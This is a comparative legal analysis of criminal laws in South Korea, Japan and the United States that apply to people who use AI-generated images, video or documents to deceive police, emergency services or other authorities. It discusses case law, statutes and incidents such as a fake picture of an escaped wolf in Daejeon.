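# Criminal laws against deceiving public authorities with synthetic media: a comparison of countries

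## What counts as deceiving the authorities, and what a crime must contain

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or documents made or altered with AI so that they look or sound real. Making them is not in itself a crime, and people use them for art, satire and teaching. Some people have also used them to make police, rescue services, city governments or courts believe something untrue, such as that a burglar is in the house or that a bridge has collapsed. In November 2026, a fake image of a collapsed bridge worried police near Grand Rapids, Michigan (Dunmire, *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police*, 2026). Prosecutors in several countries have brought charges over such fakes, under laws that differ a good deal in what they forbid.

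Most of those laws are older than synthetic media. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §710-1014*, a note on the state's false-alarm offence, describes false fire alarms as a crime almost everywhere and gives two reasons for extending the rule to all emergency services. A false alarm wastes public resources, and it can leave crews and equipment unavailable for a real emergency. Both reasons come from 1957 comments on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, and both apply regardless of how the false alarm is made.

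Hoax callers once had little more than words to offer, but they can now use AI to support a false report with a convincing photograph. Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, a draft for the Council of Europe's committee on crime, points out that publicly available tools produce material that viewers may be unable to tell from a real recording. The paper uses the European Union AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers objects, places and events as well as people, so a picture of an invented flood qualifies. Deceiving the authorities is a small part of AI-related crime. Half the states that answered a 2025 Council of Europe survey reported investigations or case law on crimes involving AI, and 77% of the offences they reported concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

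### How a fake reaches an authority

The clearest case is sending a fake directly to an official. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, supported a false report of a break-in and sexual battery with a ChatGPT-generated picture of a man who did not exist. Lawyers use the term "false report" for telling police or an emergency service about a crime or danger that the speaker knows does not exist.

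A fake can also circulate in public until officials act on it, even if its maker never contacts them. After a minor earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture of a wrecked bridge in Lancaster spread on social media, and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains there for about an hour and a half, as 1News reported in *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Somebody else may pass the picture to the authority, but sometimes the authority picks it up unprompted. In Daejeon, South Korea, the city government itself shared a man's AI picture of an escaped wolf, according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026).

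A fake picture can take up officials' time even if they do not believe it. In the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the rail minister Lord Hendy explained that Network Rail had treated the Lancaster picture like any other unconfirmed report. An authority that sends out an inspector because a picture might be genuine loses as many hours as one that believes the picture, but it has not quite been deceived. This difference could matter for obstruction by deception, the offence of misleading an official so that the official performs a duty wrongly or cannot perform it.

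Other fakes are made to look like the work of an official. In January 2026 a police report that someone had generated and altered with AI circulated in Romania after street protests, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Police Document Spreads Misinformation in Romania* (2026). This is impersonation, which means pretending to be a particular person or an officeholder by copying a face, voice, badge or document. The lie is about who is speaking, and the message itself might be accurate. The public usually sees the fake first. The authority becomes involved when people obey a false order or call to ask about it, or when its own staff mistake the order for a real one.

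A statute may cover one route to deceiving the authorities but not another. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, distinguished two routes in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026). He said that knowingly circulating false information with the intention to cause alarm may be an offence, and so may giving false information or fabricated evidence to the authorities. He mentioned the intention to cause alarm only for circulation.

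### The elements of an offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, and the prosecution has to prove every one of them. The conduct element is what the accused must have done, such as sending a report, posting an image or posing as an officer. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for the US Congress, explains that speech can count as conduct but a thought alone never does. Offences often also require certain circumstances at the time of the conduct. In the guide's example, a law against jaywalking at 2 p.m., jaywalking is the conduct and the hour is the circumstance. Circumstances are a large part of a false-report law, because the report has to be false and the person receiving it may have to be a police officer or an emergency dispatcher.

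The result element is an effect that the prosecution must prove, such as a diverted search, public alarm or injury. Some offences don't require one, and Texas has an offence of each type. Section 42.06 of its penal code, which the University of Texas at San Antonio summarises in *Making a False Alarm or Report*, covers anyone who knowingly circulates a false report of an emergency that "would ordinarily" cause an emergency agency to act, even if none does. Section 42.0601, as published by FindLaw, applies only if the report "causes an emergency response".

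Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklist*, a student's guide to English criminal law, states that when a crime requires a result, the prosecution must show that the accused caused it. This is easy when a caller sends a picture to a dispatcher who sends an ambulance. It is harder when a post leads to a search party only after passing through forty strangers, a local news site and a city employee.

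Whether an offence should require a result is debatable. In *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, designed a general offence of sending harmful messages that did not require actual harm. It reasoned that senders are to blame for sending something likely to cause harm, whether or not harm follows. Courts can consider any actual harm at sentencing. However, without a result requirement, a post nobody believed can be as criminal as one that sent out fire crews. To address this, the Commission required both a likelihood of harm and an intention to cause it.

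The mental element of a crime is what the accused must have known or intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks four states of mind and illustrates them with a drinking glass at a rooftop restaurant. A customer who throws the glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit them, acts purposefully. One who drops it on the crowd, almost certain that it will hit somebody but without intending it to, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge while aware of a substantial risk acts recklessly. One who leaves it there without noticing a risk that any reasonable person would have seen acts negligently.

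With synthetic media the difficulty is that the accused can have a different state of mind about each fact. Three are easy to run together:

- Knowing that something is false. Nearly everyone who generates a picture of an event knows that the event did not happen. A cartoonist who posts an AI image of the town hall under the sea knows it, and expects every reader to know it too.
- Intending to deceive. Here the accused wants somebody to take the fake for real, though not necessarily an official. A man in Qinghai, China, made an AI photograph of himself in the Yellow River to frighten his wife, and the police launched a full search, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026).
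- Intending disruption. The accused wants the alarm itself, or wants the fire engines to turn out.

Each element of the crime is harder to prove than the one before it. A saved file can show who made a picture, but prosecutors must use messages, timing or a confession to prove what that person wanted to achieve with it.

Legislatures have also set conditions that fall between knowledge and purpose. In New Jersey, under the text in Justia's *False public alarms* (2023), the accused must know that the report is false and that it is likely to cause an evacuation, public inconvenience or alarm. New York's equivalent, in the New York State Senate's *Falsely reporting an incident in the third degree*, also requires knowledge of falsity, but for reports that people circulate, alarm or inconvenience must be "not unlikely" under the circumstances. On that wording, someone who honestly expected nobody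 to be alarmed would have a much stronger argument in New Jersey than in New York. Neither law covers people who pass on a fake they believe. The Law Commission likewise left out messages that the sender believes to be true, however dangerous they are.

An offence is complete once every element is present, but someone who tries and falls short may still be guilty of an attempt. US federal law requires a substantial step towards the goal, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a dispatcher spots an AI watermark on a picture and sends nobody. The sender has already completed an offence that has no result element, but has at most attempted one that requires an emergency response. Attempt also generally requires that the accused meant to bring about the missing result. Where the offence requires a response, a prankster who knew the picture was false but wanted no one to come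 may therefore be guilty of neither the completed offence nor an attempt. Countries also differ in which offences they punish when merely attempted.

### General offences and AI-specific ones

Police and prosecutors have mostly turned to general offences, which do not mention AI. A man in Cicero, New York, was charged with falsely reporting an incident after he blamed ice from a patrol car for damage to his own car and supplied an AI-altered photograph, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). A Maryland woman who had sent her husband an AI picture of an intruder as a prank faced two charges of making false statements, according to MyMCMedia's *North Bethesda woman charged with using AI to report a fake burglary*. The elements of these offences explain the choice, because a claim about ice that was never there is false whether the person supports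 it with a generated photograph, a doctored one, or none.

Some governments defend technology-neutral drafting as a principle. According to Peralta Gutiérrez, the Netherlands told the Council of Europe that how content is produced does not determine which offence applies. The Law Commission argued that a law tied to one technology goes out of date and punishes the same message differently depending on the medium. Lim (2025), in *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes*, is more guarded about Malaysia, concluding that existing provisions may cover most deepfake offences but are mainly reactive.

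An AI-specific law can raise the penalty, as in Peru, where the use of AI is an aggravating factor in certain crimes. It can also make people liable at an earlier stage. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers making a sexual deepfake even if nobody shares it, as the Law Gazette explains. Finally, it can close a gap where an older offence requires a real victim, a problem Peralta Gutiérrez describes for wholly artificial images of child abuse. False-report law hardly has that gap, since it has always covered reports of things that do not exist.

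The law can instead impose a labelling duty, which requires people to disclose that content was made or altered with AI. A person can breach this duty without deceiving anybody. The AI Act contains such a duty, but its penalties are administrative. Peralta Gutiérrez notes that the Act does not apply to people using AI for purely personal ends, which seems to exclude most pranksters.

These additions make the crime harder to prove. If AI is an element of the crime, the prosecution must show that AI made the picture. Nearly two weeks after the Lancaster closure, the image's origin was still unverified and the use of AI was only suspected, according to the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). A prosecutor using a general offence would not need to prove that AI was used.

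Governments have not agreed on an approach. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that in January 2026 sixteen delegations answered a questionnaire on a possible international instrument. They disagreed most about deepfakes that mislead the public and seriously affect democratic processes, public order or security. Eight wanted the instrument to cover these deepfakes, three did not, and others hesitated, one because of concerns about freedom of expression. According to the Council of Europe, the working group has since been preparing a non-binding Recommendation on deepfakes.

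### A test image and four questions

Real cases differ in too many ways at once for a clean comparison of laws, so an invented one is useful. On a night of heavy rain, someone uses an AI generator to make a picture of a car trapped in a flooded road tunnel, one that local people would recognise. There is no car, and the tunnel is dry. What happens next can vary:

1. The maker sends the picture to an emergency line and asks for help.
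2. The maker posts it as a joke in a group chat. A member forwards it, and it reaches city hall, which acts on it.
3. The maker posts it publicly and no official acts on it.
4. The maker posts it with a clear label stating that it is AI-generated.
5. The maker produces a video instead, in which the city's real mayor appears to announce an evacuation because of the flood.

The emergency call is a direct lie to an authority. In the group chat, the maker knows the picture is false but may not want anyone outside the chat to believe it, and the official response depends on what other people choose to do after the post. The ignored post has no result. With the label, it is doubtful whether there is any deception, at least until somebody crops the label off. Only the mayor video imitates a real officeholder.

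Four questions can then be put to any country's law:

- Impersonation: must the accused have pretended to be a particular person or an official?
- Mental element: is it enough to know that the picture is false, or must the accused have intended to deceive, to alarm or to disrupt?
- Harm: must anyone have suffered injury, fear or loss, or is a likelihood of it enough?
- Disruption: must an authority have changed what it was doing, or is it enough that the fake would ordinarily have that effect?

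Harm and disruption are separate questions because either can occur without the other. A fake picture of a flooded tunnel can keep a rescue crew out for half the night without harming anyone. It can also terrify a woman who recognises her brother's car in it, even if no crew leaves the station.

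## South Korea and Japan: deception that obstructs official work

Police in South Korea and Japan have arrested people over fake pictures of escaped zoo animals, but under different kinds of offences. South Korea's offence protects public officials' work from deception, and prosecutors must prove that the deception changed what an official did. Japan has no equivalent, so its police use an offence of obstructing business, which requires only a risk of obstruction. Neither offence mentions AI or requires impersonation.

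### The elements of Article 137

Article 137 of South Korea's Criminal Act makes it a crime to use deception to obstruct a public official's performance of duty. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 10 million won, about US$7,000. The article is only one sentence long, and the courts have worked out most of the elements of the offense.

South Korea's Supreme Court (2021) defined deception as causing another person to be mistaken or ignorant about something and exploiting that for one's own purpose. The offence under Article 137 is complete only if the deceived person acts wrongly as a result. If the accused did not prevent a specific duty from being performed or make it harder to perform, they have at most attempted the offence, and Article 137 does not punish attempts.

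The case concerned a secret ballot, not a false report. Ten members of a district council in Busan had agreed whom to elect as chair and where on the ballot paper each of them would write the name, so that they could identify anyone who voted differently. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing the acting chair's duty to run a secret ballot. The lower courts convicted them, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because a plan that could have undermined an official's work was not enough for the offence. It noted, among other reasons, that nobody had arranged to check where the names were written, and that the tellers had looked only at the number of papers and the names on them.

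The offence requires little disruption, however. In November 2024 the Supreme Court (2024) ruled on a caller who had dialled 112, the police emergency number, and falsely reported a sexual assault by a man posing as a delivery worker. An officer arrived within four minutes. Six patrol cars and a team of detectives followed, and police questioned people and searched the area for about half an hour. They also paid for a night's lodging for the caller and provided a smartwatch linked to an emergency protection system.

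An appeal court in Incheon had acquitted the caller of obstruction by deception, reasoning that the officers had only done their ordinary job and that there was no sign that other calls went unanswered or another district was left without police. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the offence is normally complete when a false report makes officers rush to a scene with no time to check it, and they take steps they would not have taken had they known the truth. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone else went without help.

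The intent required for a conviction is less clear. In January 1970 the Supreme Court considered the case of a destitute man who had falsely turned himself in as a spy, hoping that it would lead to a job. The court held that Article 137 requires an intention to obstruct official work, and that his only aim had been to find employment. His intention to deceive the police was not enough. However, Korean criminal law generally treats people as intending a result if they foresee it as possible and accept it, which is easier to prove than that disruption was their goal.

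### When officials could have found the truth

The Supreme Court treated the later investigation of the 112 call differently from the emergency response. Detectives had worked on the case for about seven weeks, and the court upheld the acquittal for the investigation. It reasoned that investigators must gather evidence whatever a suspect tells them, and that suspects have no duty to tell them the truth. If investigators accept a false statement or false evidence without looking into it properly, the court attributes the result to their inadequate investigation rather than the deception.

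The caller had supplied a phone video as evidence. According to the appeal court, the investigator easily established that the report was false after asking detailed questions about suspicious points in how the video was made and how it ended, interviewing the accused man, and reading the pair's messages.

Actively fabricating evidence can still be a crime. In July 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a driver who had caused an accident while drunk and gave the police another person's blood as his own. Under the court's test, the accused must have actively fabricated the evidence, and it must be good enough that a reasonably thorough investigation would not have exposed it. A suspect who merely says "I had nothing to drink" does not meet this test, nor does one who hands over an obvious forgery.

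The court makes a similar distinction for officials who enforce a prohibition. In March 2022 the Supreme Court (2022) ruled on two people from a television programme who had taken hidden recording equipment into a detention centre. Under the ruling, a person commits obstruction by deceiving officers who are actually carrying out checks, so that they cannot do their work. Merely breaking a rule without being noticed is not obstruction, though it may carry its own penalty.

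These rulings make the quality of a fake legally important, which is unusual for a false-report offence. Submitting a flawless generated photograph would be an offence, but submitting one with a garbled street sign might not be if a detective accepts it without a second look. The standard could also shift. Better image generators make it harder for a careful investigator to spot a fake, but if police start to check files routinely for AI watermarks, skipping that check may count as an inadequate investigation. Quality should matter much less in an emergency call, because the court accepts that officers have no time to check.

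### The escaped wolf in Daejeon

On April 8, 2026, a two-year-old wolf named Neukgu dug under a fence at O-World, a zoo in the city of Daejeon. Hours later, a 40-year-old man posted a picture of the wolf trotting along a public street, according to PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026). Police allege that he used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photograph of a Daejeon street and posted the result in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*.

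Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested* reports that after the picture had been reported to the search authorities, the city sent residents an emergency text message warning that the wolf had headed for the O-World intersection. The city also used the picture in its briefings, and the fire department used it in official announcements. Search teams moved from the hills near the zoo to Sajung-dong, a neighbourhood where the wolf had not appeared.

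Police traced the man by comparing the picture with security camera footage from around the zoo. They then checked his upload history and confirmed that he had used AI programs. They accused him of obstruction by deception. He reportedly admitted it and said he had done it "for fun".

English-language reports say police "arrested" him, a word used to translate two different Korean terms. *Geomgeo* means that police have identified and caught a suspect, who may then go home. *Gusok* means that a judge has issued a warrant to hold the suspect in custody. Neither Asia Business Daily nor the AFP story in The Star mentions a warrant, so it is unclear whether he spent any time in detention. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an indictment or verdict. His admission to the police is not a conviction, and no court is known to have ruled on whether Article 137 covers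 what he did.

The result element looks like the strongest part of the case. Search teams moved and the city sent a text message because officials believed the picture, and that kind of response counts under the 2024 ruling. The press briefing is weaker evidence, since officials preparing it may have had time to examine a photograph from an unknown source. A court could treat the briefing separately from the search and the text message, as the Supreme Court separated the emergency response from the investigation.

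Police went further and said that the picture had delayed the wolf's capture "by as many as nine days", according to The Star, but the evidence does not support this. The wolf was free for only nine days, so a nine-day delay would mean that the search teams would otherwise have caught him almost immediately. Yet he kept evading them despite several sightings and a search that involved drones, thermal cameras and hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops. They caught him on April 17 after a tip about a sighting in a park. The picture plausibly wasted hours of the search when the wolf was still close to the zoo and perhaps easiest to catch. How many days it delayed his capture, if any, is unknown.

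To prove the offence, the prosecution only has to show that officials did something they would not otherwise have done. The length of the delay matters more for the sentence, and a judge who accepted the police figure of nine days could also punish the man for delay caused by bad luck and difficult terrain.

Intent is harder for the prosecution to prove. Every caller in the Supreme Court's emergency cases spoke directly to the police or fire service, and must have expected a response. If the allegation about the group chat is right, the man sent the picture to his colleagues, and somebody else gave it to the authorities. "For fun" is a motive, and doesn't establish whether he intended to obstruct official work. A person might find it funny to fool a colleague or to make emergency services search for a wolf that isn't there, but only the second involves an intention to obstruct.

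Prosecutors could argue that he foresaw the picture reaching the search teams and accepted that it might, since the whole city was looking for the wolf, the picture showed a recognisable place near the zoo, and any colleague who believed it had a good reason to call the police. The defence could answer that people routinely share jokes about the news without expecting the fire department to act on them, and could cite the false spy of 1970. His messages in the chat would probably be the best evidence. If a colleague had asked whether the picture was real and he had said yes, or if he had kept quiet after the emergency text went out, it would be much easier to infer that he accepted the consequences.

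In another Korean case, whether the offence applies depends largely on how the authorities responded. An AI-generated picture of a supposed murder suspect in Tongyeong circulated widely online, disrupted the police investigation and led the authorities to issue a correction, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Suspect Image Disrupts Murder Investigation in Tongyeong* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. If detectives relied on the picture, a court would have to ask whether they should have checked it first. If they recognised it as fake and lost time only in correcting it, they were never mistaken, and it is doubtful that the offence applies.

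### The fabricated chats in Daegu

In Daegu, a person in their twenties accused of obtaining loan money by fraud used AI to fabricate a cash withdrawal slip and conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. The police decided not to send the fraud case to prosecutors. The complainant, who had told the truth, then stood trial for making a false accusation. *The Defendant Switched by Fabricated Evidence* (Yoon, 2026) describes how the deception was exposed during that trial, at which the forger also lied as a witness.

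The trial prosecutor listened to the complainant's protests, traced bank accounts, carried out searches and found that the evidence was false. Prosecutors withdrew the charge against the complainant. They detained the forger and indicted them for perjury, obstruction by deception and other offences that Yoon does not list. Seoul Shinmun's *Victim Made a Defendant by "Fake KakaoTalk" Created with AI* (2026) also reports that the forger was indicted while in detention, so there is no doubt about custody, unlike in the wolf case. There is no known verdict.

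The perjury charge covers the lies told in court, while obstruction by deception covers interference with the investigators' work. Article 155 of South Korea's Criminal Act also makes it an offence to fabricate evidence, but only in someone else's criminal case. It does not apply to suspects who forge evidence to clear themselves, so Article 137 is the main charge for the first stage of the Daegu deception.

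Intent is far easier to prove in the Daegu case than in the wolf case, because the forger wanted the police to reach a wrong conclusion and supplied the evidence for it. The first part of the 2003 test is also met, since inventing a conversation and a bank document goes well beyond a false denial. The defence is more likely to contest the second part. The prosecutor exposed the forgery by tracing accounts, a standard step in a fraud investigation, so the defence can argue that the police would have found the truth if they had done the same. However, the chats and the slip supported each other, and they convinced both the police and the prosecutors who charged the complainant.

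The complainant suffered most from the deception, yet if that defence succeeded, the obstruction charge would be weaker the less carefully the police had protected the complainant from it. The perjury charge does not have this problem.

### Lesser Korean penalties for false reports

In South Korea, a person can be penalised for a false emergency report even if no official believes it or sends anyone. Under the Minor Offences Act, falsely reporting a nonexistent crime or disaster to a public official is punishable by a fine of up to 600,000 won or detention of under 30 days. Since July 2024, a separate law on 112 police calls has also allowed an administrative fine of up to 5 million won. The fire service law sets the same maximum for false reports of fires and other emergencies.

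A false report can bring a fine of 600,000 won or five years in prison, depending mostly on how officials respond. In October 2022 the Supreme Court (2022) ruled on the case of a man who had called 119, the fire and ambulance number, about a fire that did not exist. The lower court had convicted him of both false reporting and obstruction by deception. The Supreme Court held that once a false report becomes the means of obstruction, the obstruction offence absorbs the lesser one, leaving a single conviction. It let the sentence stand because the lower court's mistake had made no practical difference.

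The lesser penalties apply only to people who report something to an official, so they do not cover synthetic media posted in a group chat. If a court found that the man in Daejeon did not intend to obstruct official work, it could not easily convict him of making a false report instead.

Police can use another law against public posts. In July 2026 they sent prosecutors the case of a YouTuber in his forties whose AI videos showed, among other things, Chinese police officers attacking protesters in Seoul. Seoul Shinmun's *YouTuber Who Posted AI-Made False Videos Referred to Prosecutors* (2026) reports that he was suspected of an offence under the Framework Act on Telecommunications, that he was not in detention, and that he had earned about 10 million won from repeated false posts. The Constitutional Court struck down the Act's broader ban on false communications in 2010. The provision that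 survives covers only false communications made for gain or to harm others, so his earnings probably made the charge possible.

Other Korean laws cover deepfakes of people and forged police identification. A court fined a would-be candidate 2 million won under the election deepfake rule, as Lee (2026) reported in *First Deepfake Campaigning Complaint Ends in Conviction*. Other laws were available against a robber in Jeju who used an AI-forged police card, a case described in the OECD's *AI-Generated Police ID Used in Robbery of Single Woman in Jeju* (2026).

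### Japan's offence of obstructing business

Article 95 of Japan's Penal Code punishes obstruction of official duties only when it involves violence or threats, so prosecutors use Article 233 in cases of deception. That article covers obstructing another's business by spreading false rumours or by "fraudulent means", with a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. The wording about rumours is useful for synthetic media because it fits a picture posted publicly at least as well as one sent to a particular person.

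Police work does not obviously count as "business". Japan's Supreme Court asks whether the officials were exercising coercive power over citizens. In 1987 it held that the work of a prefectural assembly committee was business because the committee was not exercising such power. In 2000 it held the same for the registration of election candidates, in a case that included fraudulent means. The theory is that officials who can use force can overcome resistance themselves, while officials who can't need the same protection as private businesses.

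In March 2009, the Tokyo High Court applied this protection to police officers, although a simple reading would exclude them because they can use force. A man had posted a false threat online to carry out an indiscriminate killing at a railway station, and police had been deployed to prevent it. The court upheld his conviction because officers cannot use force against an anonymous online lie as they could against a man blocking a doorway. The lie had kept them from patrols and other work.

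In 2018, the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court upheld a man's conviction for the same offence over a prank he was filming for YouTube. In Fukui, he had dropped a bag of white sugar in front of a police officer and run away so that the officer would think it contained drugs. The prank was for entertainment, like the wolf picture, but he had aimed it at a police officer, so the court did not have to consider a joke that reached the authorities through other people.

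Critics of this case law argue that if Article 95 protects official duties only from violence and threats, the legislature may have chosen not to punish deception of the police, and using Article 233 to punish it undoes that choice. The Korean Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2009, in a case about a disturbance at a police office. It held that South Korea's own business-obstruction offence does not protect public duties, so Korean prosecutors who want to punish deception of an official must meet the requirements of Article 137.

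This matters because the business offences are easier to prove. South Korea's Supreme Court (2026) confirmed in August, in a case about a returned school-bus registration certificate, that business obstruction requires only a risk of obstruction. Japan's Supreme Court had held by 1953 that conduct capable of obstructing business is also enough for the Japanese offence. Many Japanese scholars disagree because the article refers to a person who "obstructs" business. The dispute has limited practical effect on emergency hoaxes, since police usually learn of a hoax because somebody has already responded to it.

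The best-known Japanese case involved a genuine photograph rather than AI. On April 14, 2016, just after a strong earthquake struck Kumamoto, a man posted a photograph on Twitter of a lion in a street at night and wrote that it had escaped from a nearby zoo. The photograph came from South Africa, and no lion had escaped. The city's zoo received more than 100 phone calls. In July, police arrested the man, a 20-year-old living hundreds of kilometres away in Kanagawa, on suspicion of obstructing the zoo's business by fraudulent means. He said he had meant it as a joke. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2017 without indicting him, so no court ruled on it.

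The Kumamoto post and the Daejeon picture are much alike, but the police theories differ. In Kumamoto, the theory was that the post obstructed the work of zoo staff, who had to answer frightened callers during a disaster. The offence did not require proof that the staff believed the post, and they could presumably see that the lions were in their cages. Article 137, as the Korean Supreme Court defines it, would be hard to apply to those facts, because the post deceived members of the public and the people whose work suffered knew the truth. The Japanese offence also protects private businesses, so the city's ownership of the zoo made no difference.

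Japan's Minor Offences Act also punishes falsely reporting a crime or disaster to a public official, with a short detention or a fine of less than 10,000 yen. As in South Korea, the offence covers a report to an official but not an online post.

### The flooded tunnel under both laws

If the invented picture of a car in a flooded tunnel appeared in Seoul or Tokyo, the likely results under each country's main offence would be as follows.

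| What the maker does | South Korea, Article 137 | Japan, Article 233 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an emergency line | Guilty if officials respond; otherwise only the lesser penalties | Guilty, probably even if nobody responds |
| Posts it as a joke in a group chat, and it reaches city hall | Officials acted on it, but intent is in dispute | Intent is in dispute, but only as to a risk of obstruction |
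| Posts it publicly, and no official acts | Not guilty | Possibly guilty, if it was likely to obstruct work |
| Posts it with a clear AI label | Almost certainly not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Posts a fake video of the mayor ordering an evacuation | Guilty only if an official is misled into acting | Probably guilty if calls overwhelm city hall |

The two countries differ most on the mayor video. City staff would know within minutes that it was fake, but they might spend all night telling residents to stay at home. In Japan that is close to the Kumamoto case. In South Korea deceiving residents would not be enough, so prosecutors would need to find an official who believed the video, such as a police officer who closed a road because of it. Imitating the mayor makes the video more convincing but is not an element of either offence.

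In Japan, whether the ignored public post is a crime depends on how seriously courts take the risk of obstruction. A realistic picture of a named tunnel, posted during a storm, could easily have brought out a fire crew, and the 1953 view does not require that a crew actually went out. A judge might still hesitate to convict over a post viewed only eleven times. The question does not arise in South Korea, where the offence requires an official response.

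It would be hard to prove that the maker of the labelled version intended to deceive or obstruct, even if someone else later cropped off the label and sent the picture to the fire service. The maker would be at risk only if the label was so small or so easily lost that it looked like an excuse prepared in advance.

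## United States: false reports and induced alarm

In the United States, the charge against the man who faked a picture of the escaped wolf would have depended on the state. Policing is mostly local, each state writes its own criminal code, and Congress has never made it a general crime to lie to the police. Federal law covers lies to federal agencies and hoaxes about certain serious crimes. State laws on false reports and false alarms cover almost everything else, including a faked image of a burglar on a sofa.

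### The wording in five states

The wording varies considerably between states, as the offences below from New York, Florida, Ohio, Texas and Maryland show. None of them mentions AI or requires impersonation, and in all of them a person who spreads a false report is guilty only if they knew it was false.

| Offence | Who must receive the falsehood | Mental element beyond knowing it is false | Result element |
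|---|---|---|---|
| New York § 240.50, falsely reporting an incident | Police or an emergency agency; or anyone, if public alarm is "not unlikely" | None | None |
| Florida § 817.49, false reports of crimes | Police or emergency service staff | Acting wilfully | None |
| Ohio § 2917.31, inducing panic | Anyone | None | Evacuation of a public place, or serious public inconvenience or alarm |
| Ohio § 2917.32, making false alarms | Police or an emergency organisation; or anyone | For reports to the public, knowing that alarm or inconvenience is likely | None |
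| Texas § 42.06, false alarm or report | Anyone | None | None, if the report would ordinarily cause a response, fear or an evacuation |
| Texas § 42.0601, false report to induce emergency response | Police, 911 or another emergency body | Recklessness about injury | An emergency response |
| Maryland § 9-501, false statement to police | A police officer | Intent to deceive and to cause an investigation or other action | None |
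| Maryland § 9-501.1, false statement about an emergency or crime | Police, 911 or another official who takes such reports | Recklessness about injury | None |

Who must receive the false information matters a great deal for synthetic media, because so many fakes go to the public first. Under the Florida Senate's *False reports of commission of crimes; penalty* (2025), the false information must reach a police officer or someone who works for an emergency service, and it must be about a crime. New York's offence covers catastrophes and emergencies as well as crimes, and it also covers warnings circulated among the public. The "not unlikely" condition applies only to those public warnings, so under the wording in FindLaw's copy of the statute, a false report made directly to an emergency agency is a crime whether or not it was likely to alarm anyone.

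In the Ohio Revised Code, *Inducing panic* applies when a false report causes people to evacuate a public place or causes serious public inconvenience or alarm. *Making false alarms* can apply even if the public stays calm, as long as the person knew the report was likely to cause alarm.

The Texas test of what a report would ordinarily cause covers more than emergency responses. Under the text in the University of Texas at Austin's *False Alarm or Report*, a report also meets the test if it would ordinarily put a person in fear of imminent serious injury or keep people out of a building, vehicle or public place. Jurors therefore have to judge the report more than the person who made it, and a convincing picture makes a conviction more likely. South Korea's courts also consider the quality of a fake, but they judge it by what a careful investigator would have noticed.

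Maryland's older offence has the most demanding mental element of the eight. The accused must have intended both to deceive the officer and to prompt an investigation or other action. The Maryland General Assembly's *Antiswatting Act of 2023* (2023) added an offence aimed at swatting, which usually means calling 911 with an invented emergency to bring a large police response to someone's address. The new offence requires recklessness instead of intent to cause action, so the accused must have disregarded the risk that a response to the false report would injure somebody.

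### How penalties rise with harm

Most of these crimes are misdemeanours by default, a less serious class of offence than felonies, and the maximum sentence is often a year in jail. The circumstances that make them felonies vary by state.

In Ohio, making a false alarm becomes a felony once it causes US$1,000 of economic harm, and the grade rises again at $7,500 and $150,000. Economic harm includes what police, fire and ambulance services spend on responding. The text does not require the accused to have foreseen these costs, so a caller who expected one patrol car could commit a felony because the dispatcher sent a helicopter. The offense of inducing panic follows a similar scale, with a higher grade if the public place is a school.

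In Florida, the crime becomes a felony if someone suffers great bodily harm or dies as a result of lawful conduct during the response, such as a legally justified police shooting. A convicted person must also repay the full cost of the response. In the statute, the legislature encourages prosecutors to adopt "a pro-prosecution policy".

Maryland's maximum prison sentence rises from three years to ten if a false report of a crime leads to a police response that causes death, serious physical injury or severe emotional distress. Emotional distress was added to the bill late, and the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2023), which describes the bill as it stood that March, lists only death and physical injury.

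New York grades false reports largely by the kind of danger invented. Falsely reporting a fire, an explosion or a release of hazardous material to an emergency agency is a felony, according to FindLaw's *Falsely reporting an incident in the second degree*, and a higher grade of felony applies to such reports about stadiums, shopping malls and other public places. An AI picture of a burning house could therefore bring a heavier charge than one of a burglar inside it, even if both drew the same number of emergency vehicles.

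### Federal hoaxes and false statements

Congress passed the main federal hoax offence, 18 USC 1038, in 2004, after a wave of anthrax hoaxes. It applies to anyone who acts with intent to convey false or misleading information, in circumstances where people may reasonably believe it, about conduct that would violate certain federal laws. Those laws mainly deal with explosives, firearms, biological and chemical weapons, attacks on aircraft, and terrorism. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, twenty if serious injury results, and life if someone dies. Courts must also order offenders to reimburse state and local emergency services.

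A hoax can violate section 1038 even if no official receives it and no one responds to it. An AI picture of a terrorist's bomb in a railway station could therefore be a federal crime as soon as its maker posts it. The main limit is that the section covers only hoaxes about the crimes it lists. It does not cover fakes of an ordinary home burglary, which is a matter for state law, or of a flood or a bridge collapsing from age, which are not crimes.

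The false-statement offence, 18 USC 1001, has no such list. It punishes people who knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, or use a false document, in a matter within federal jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if nobody believed it. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the law covered a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. Agents spent more than 100 hours on the case before they found that she had left him. He seems to have wanted to find her rather than to waste the FBI's time, but the offence does not require an intent to disrupt.

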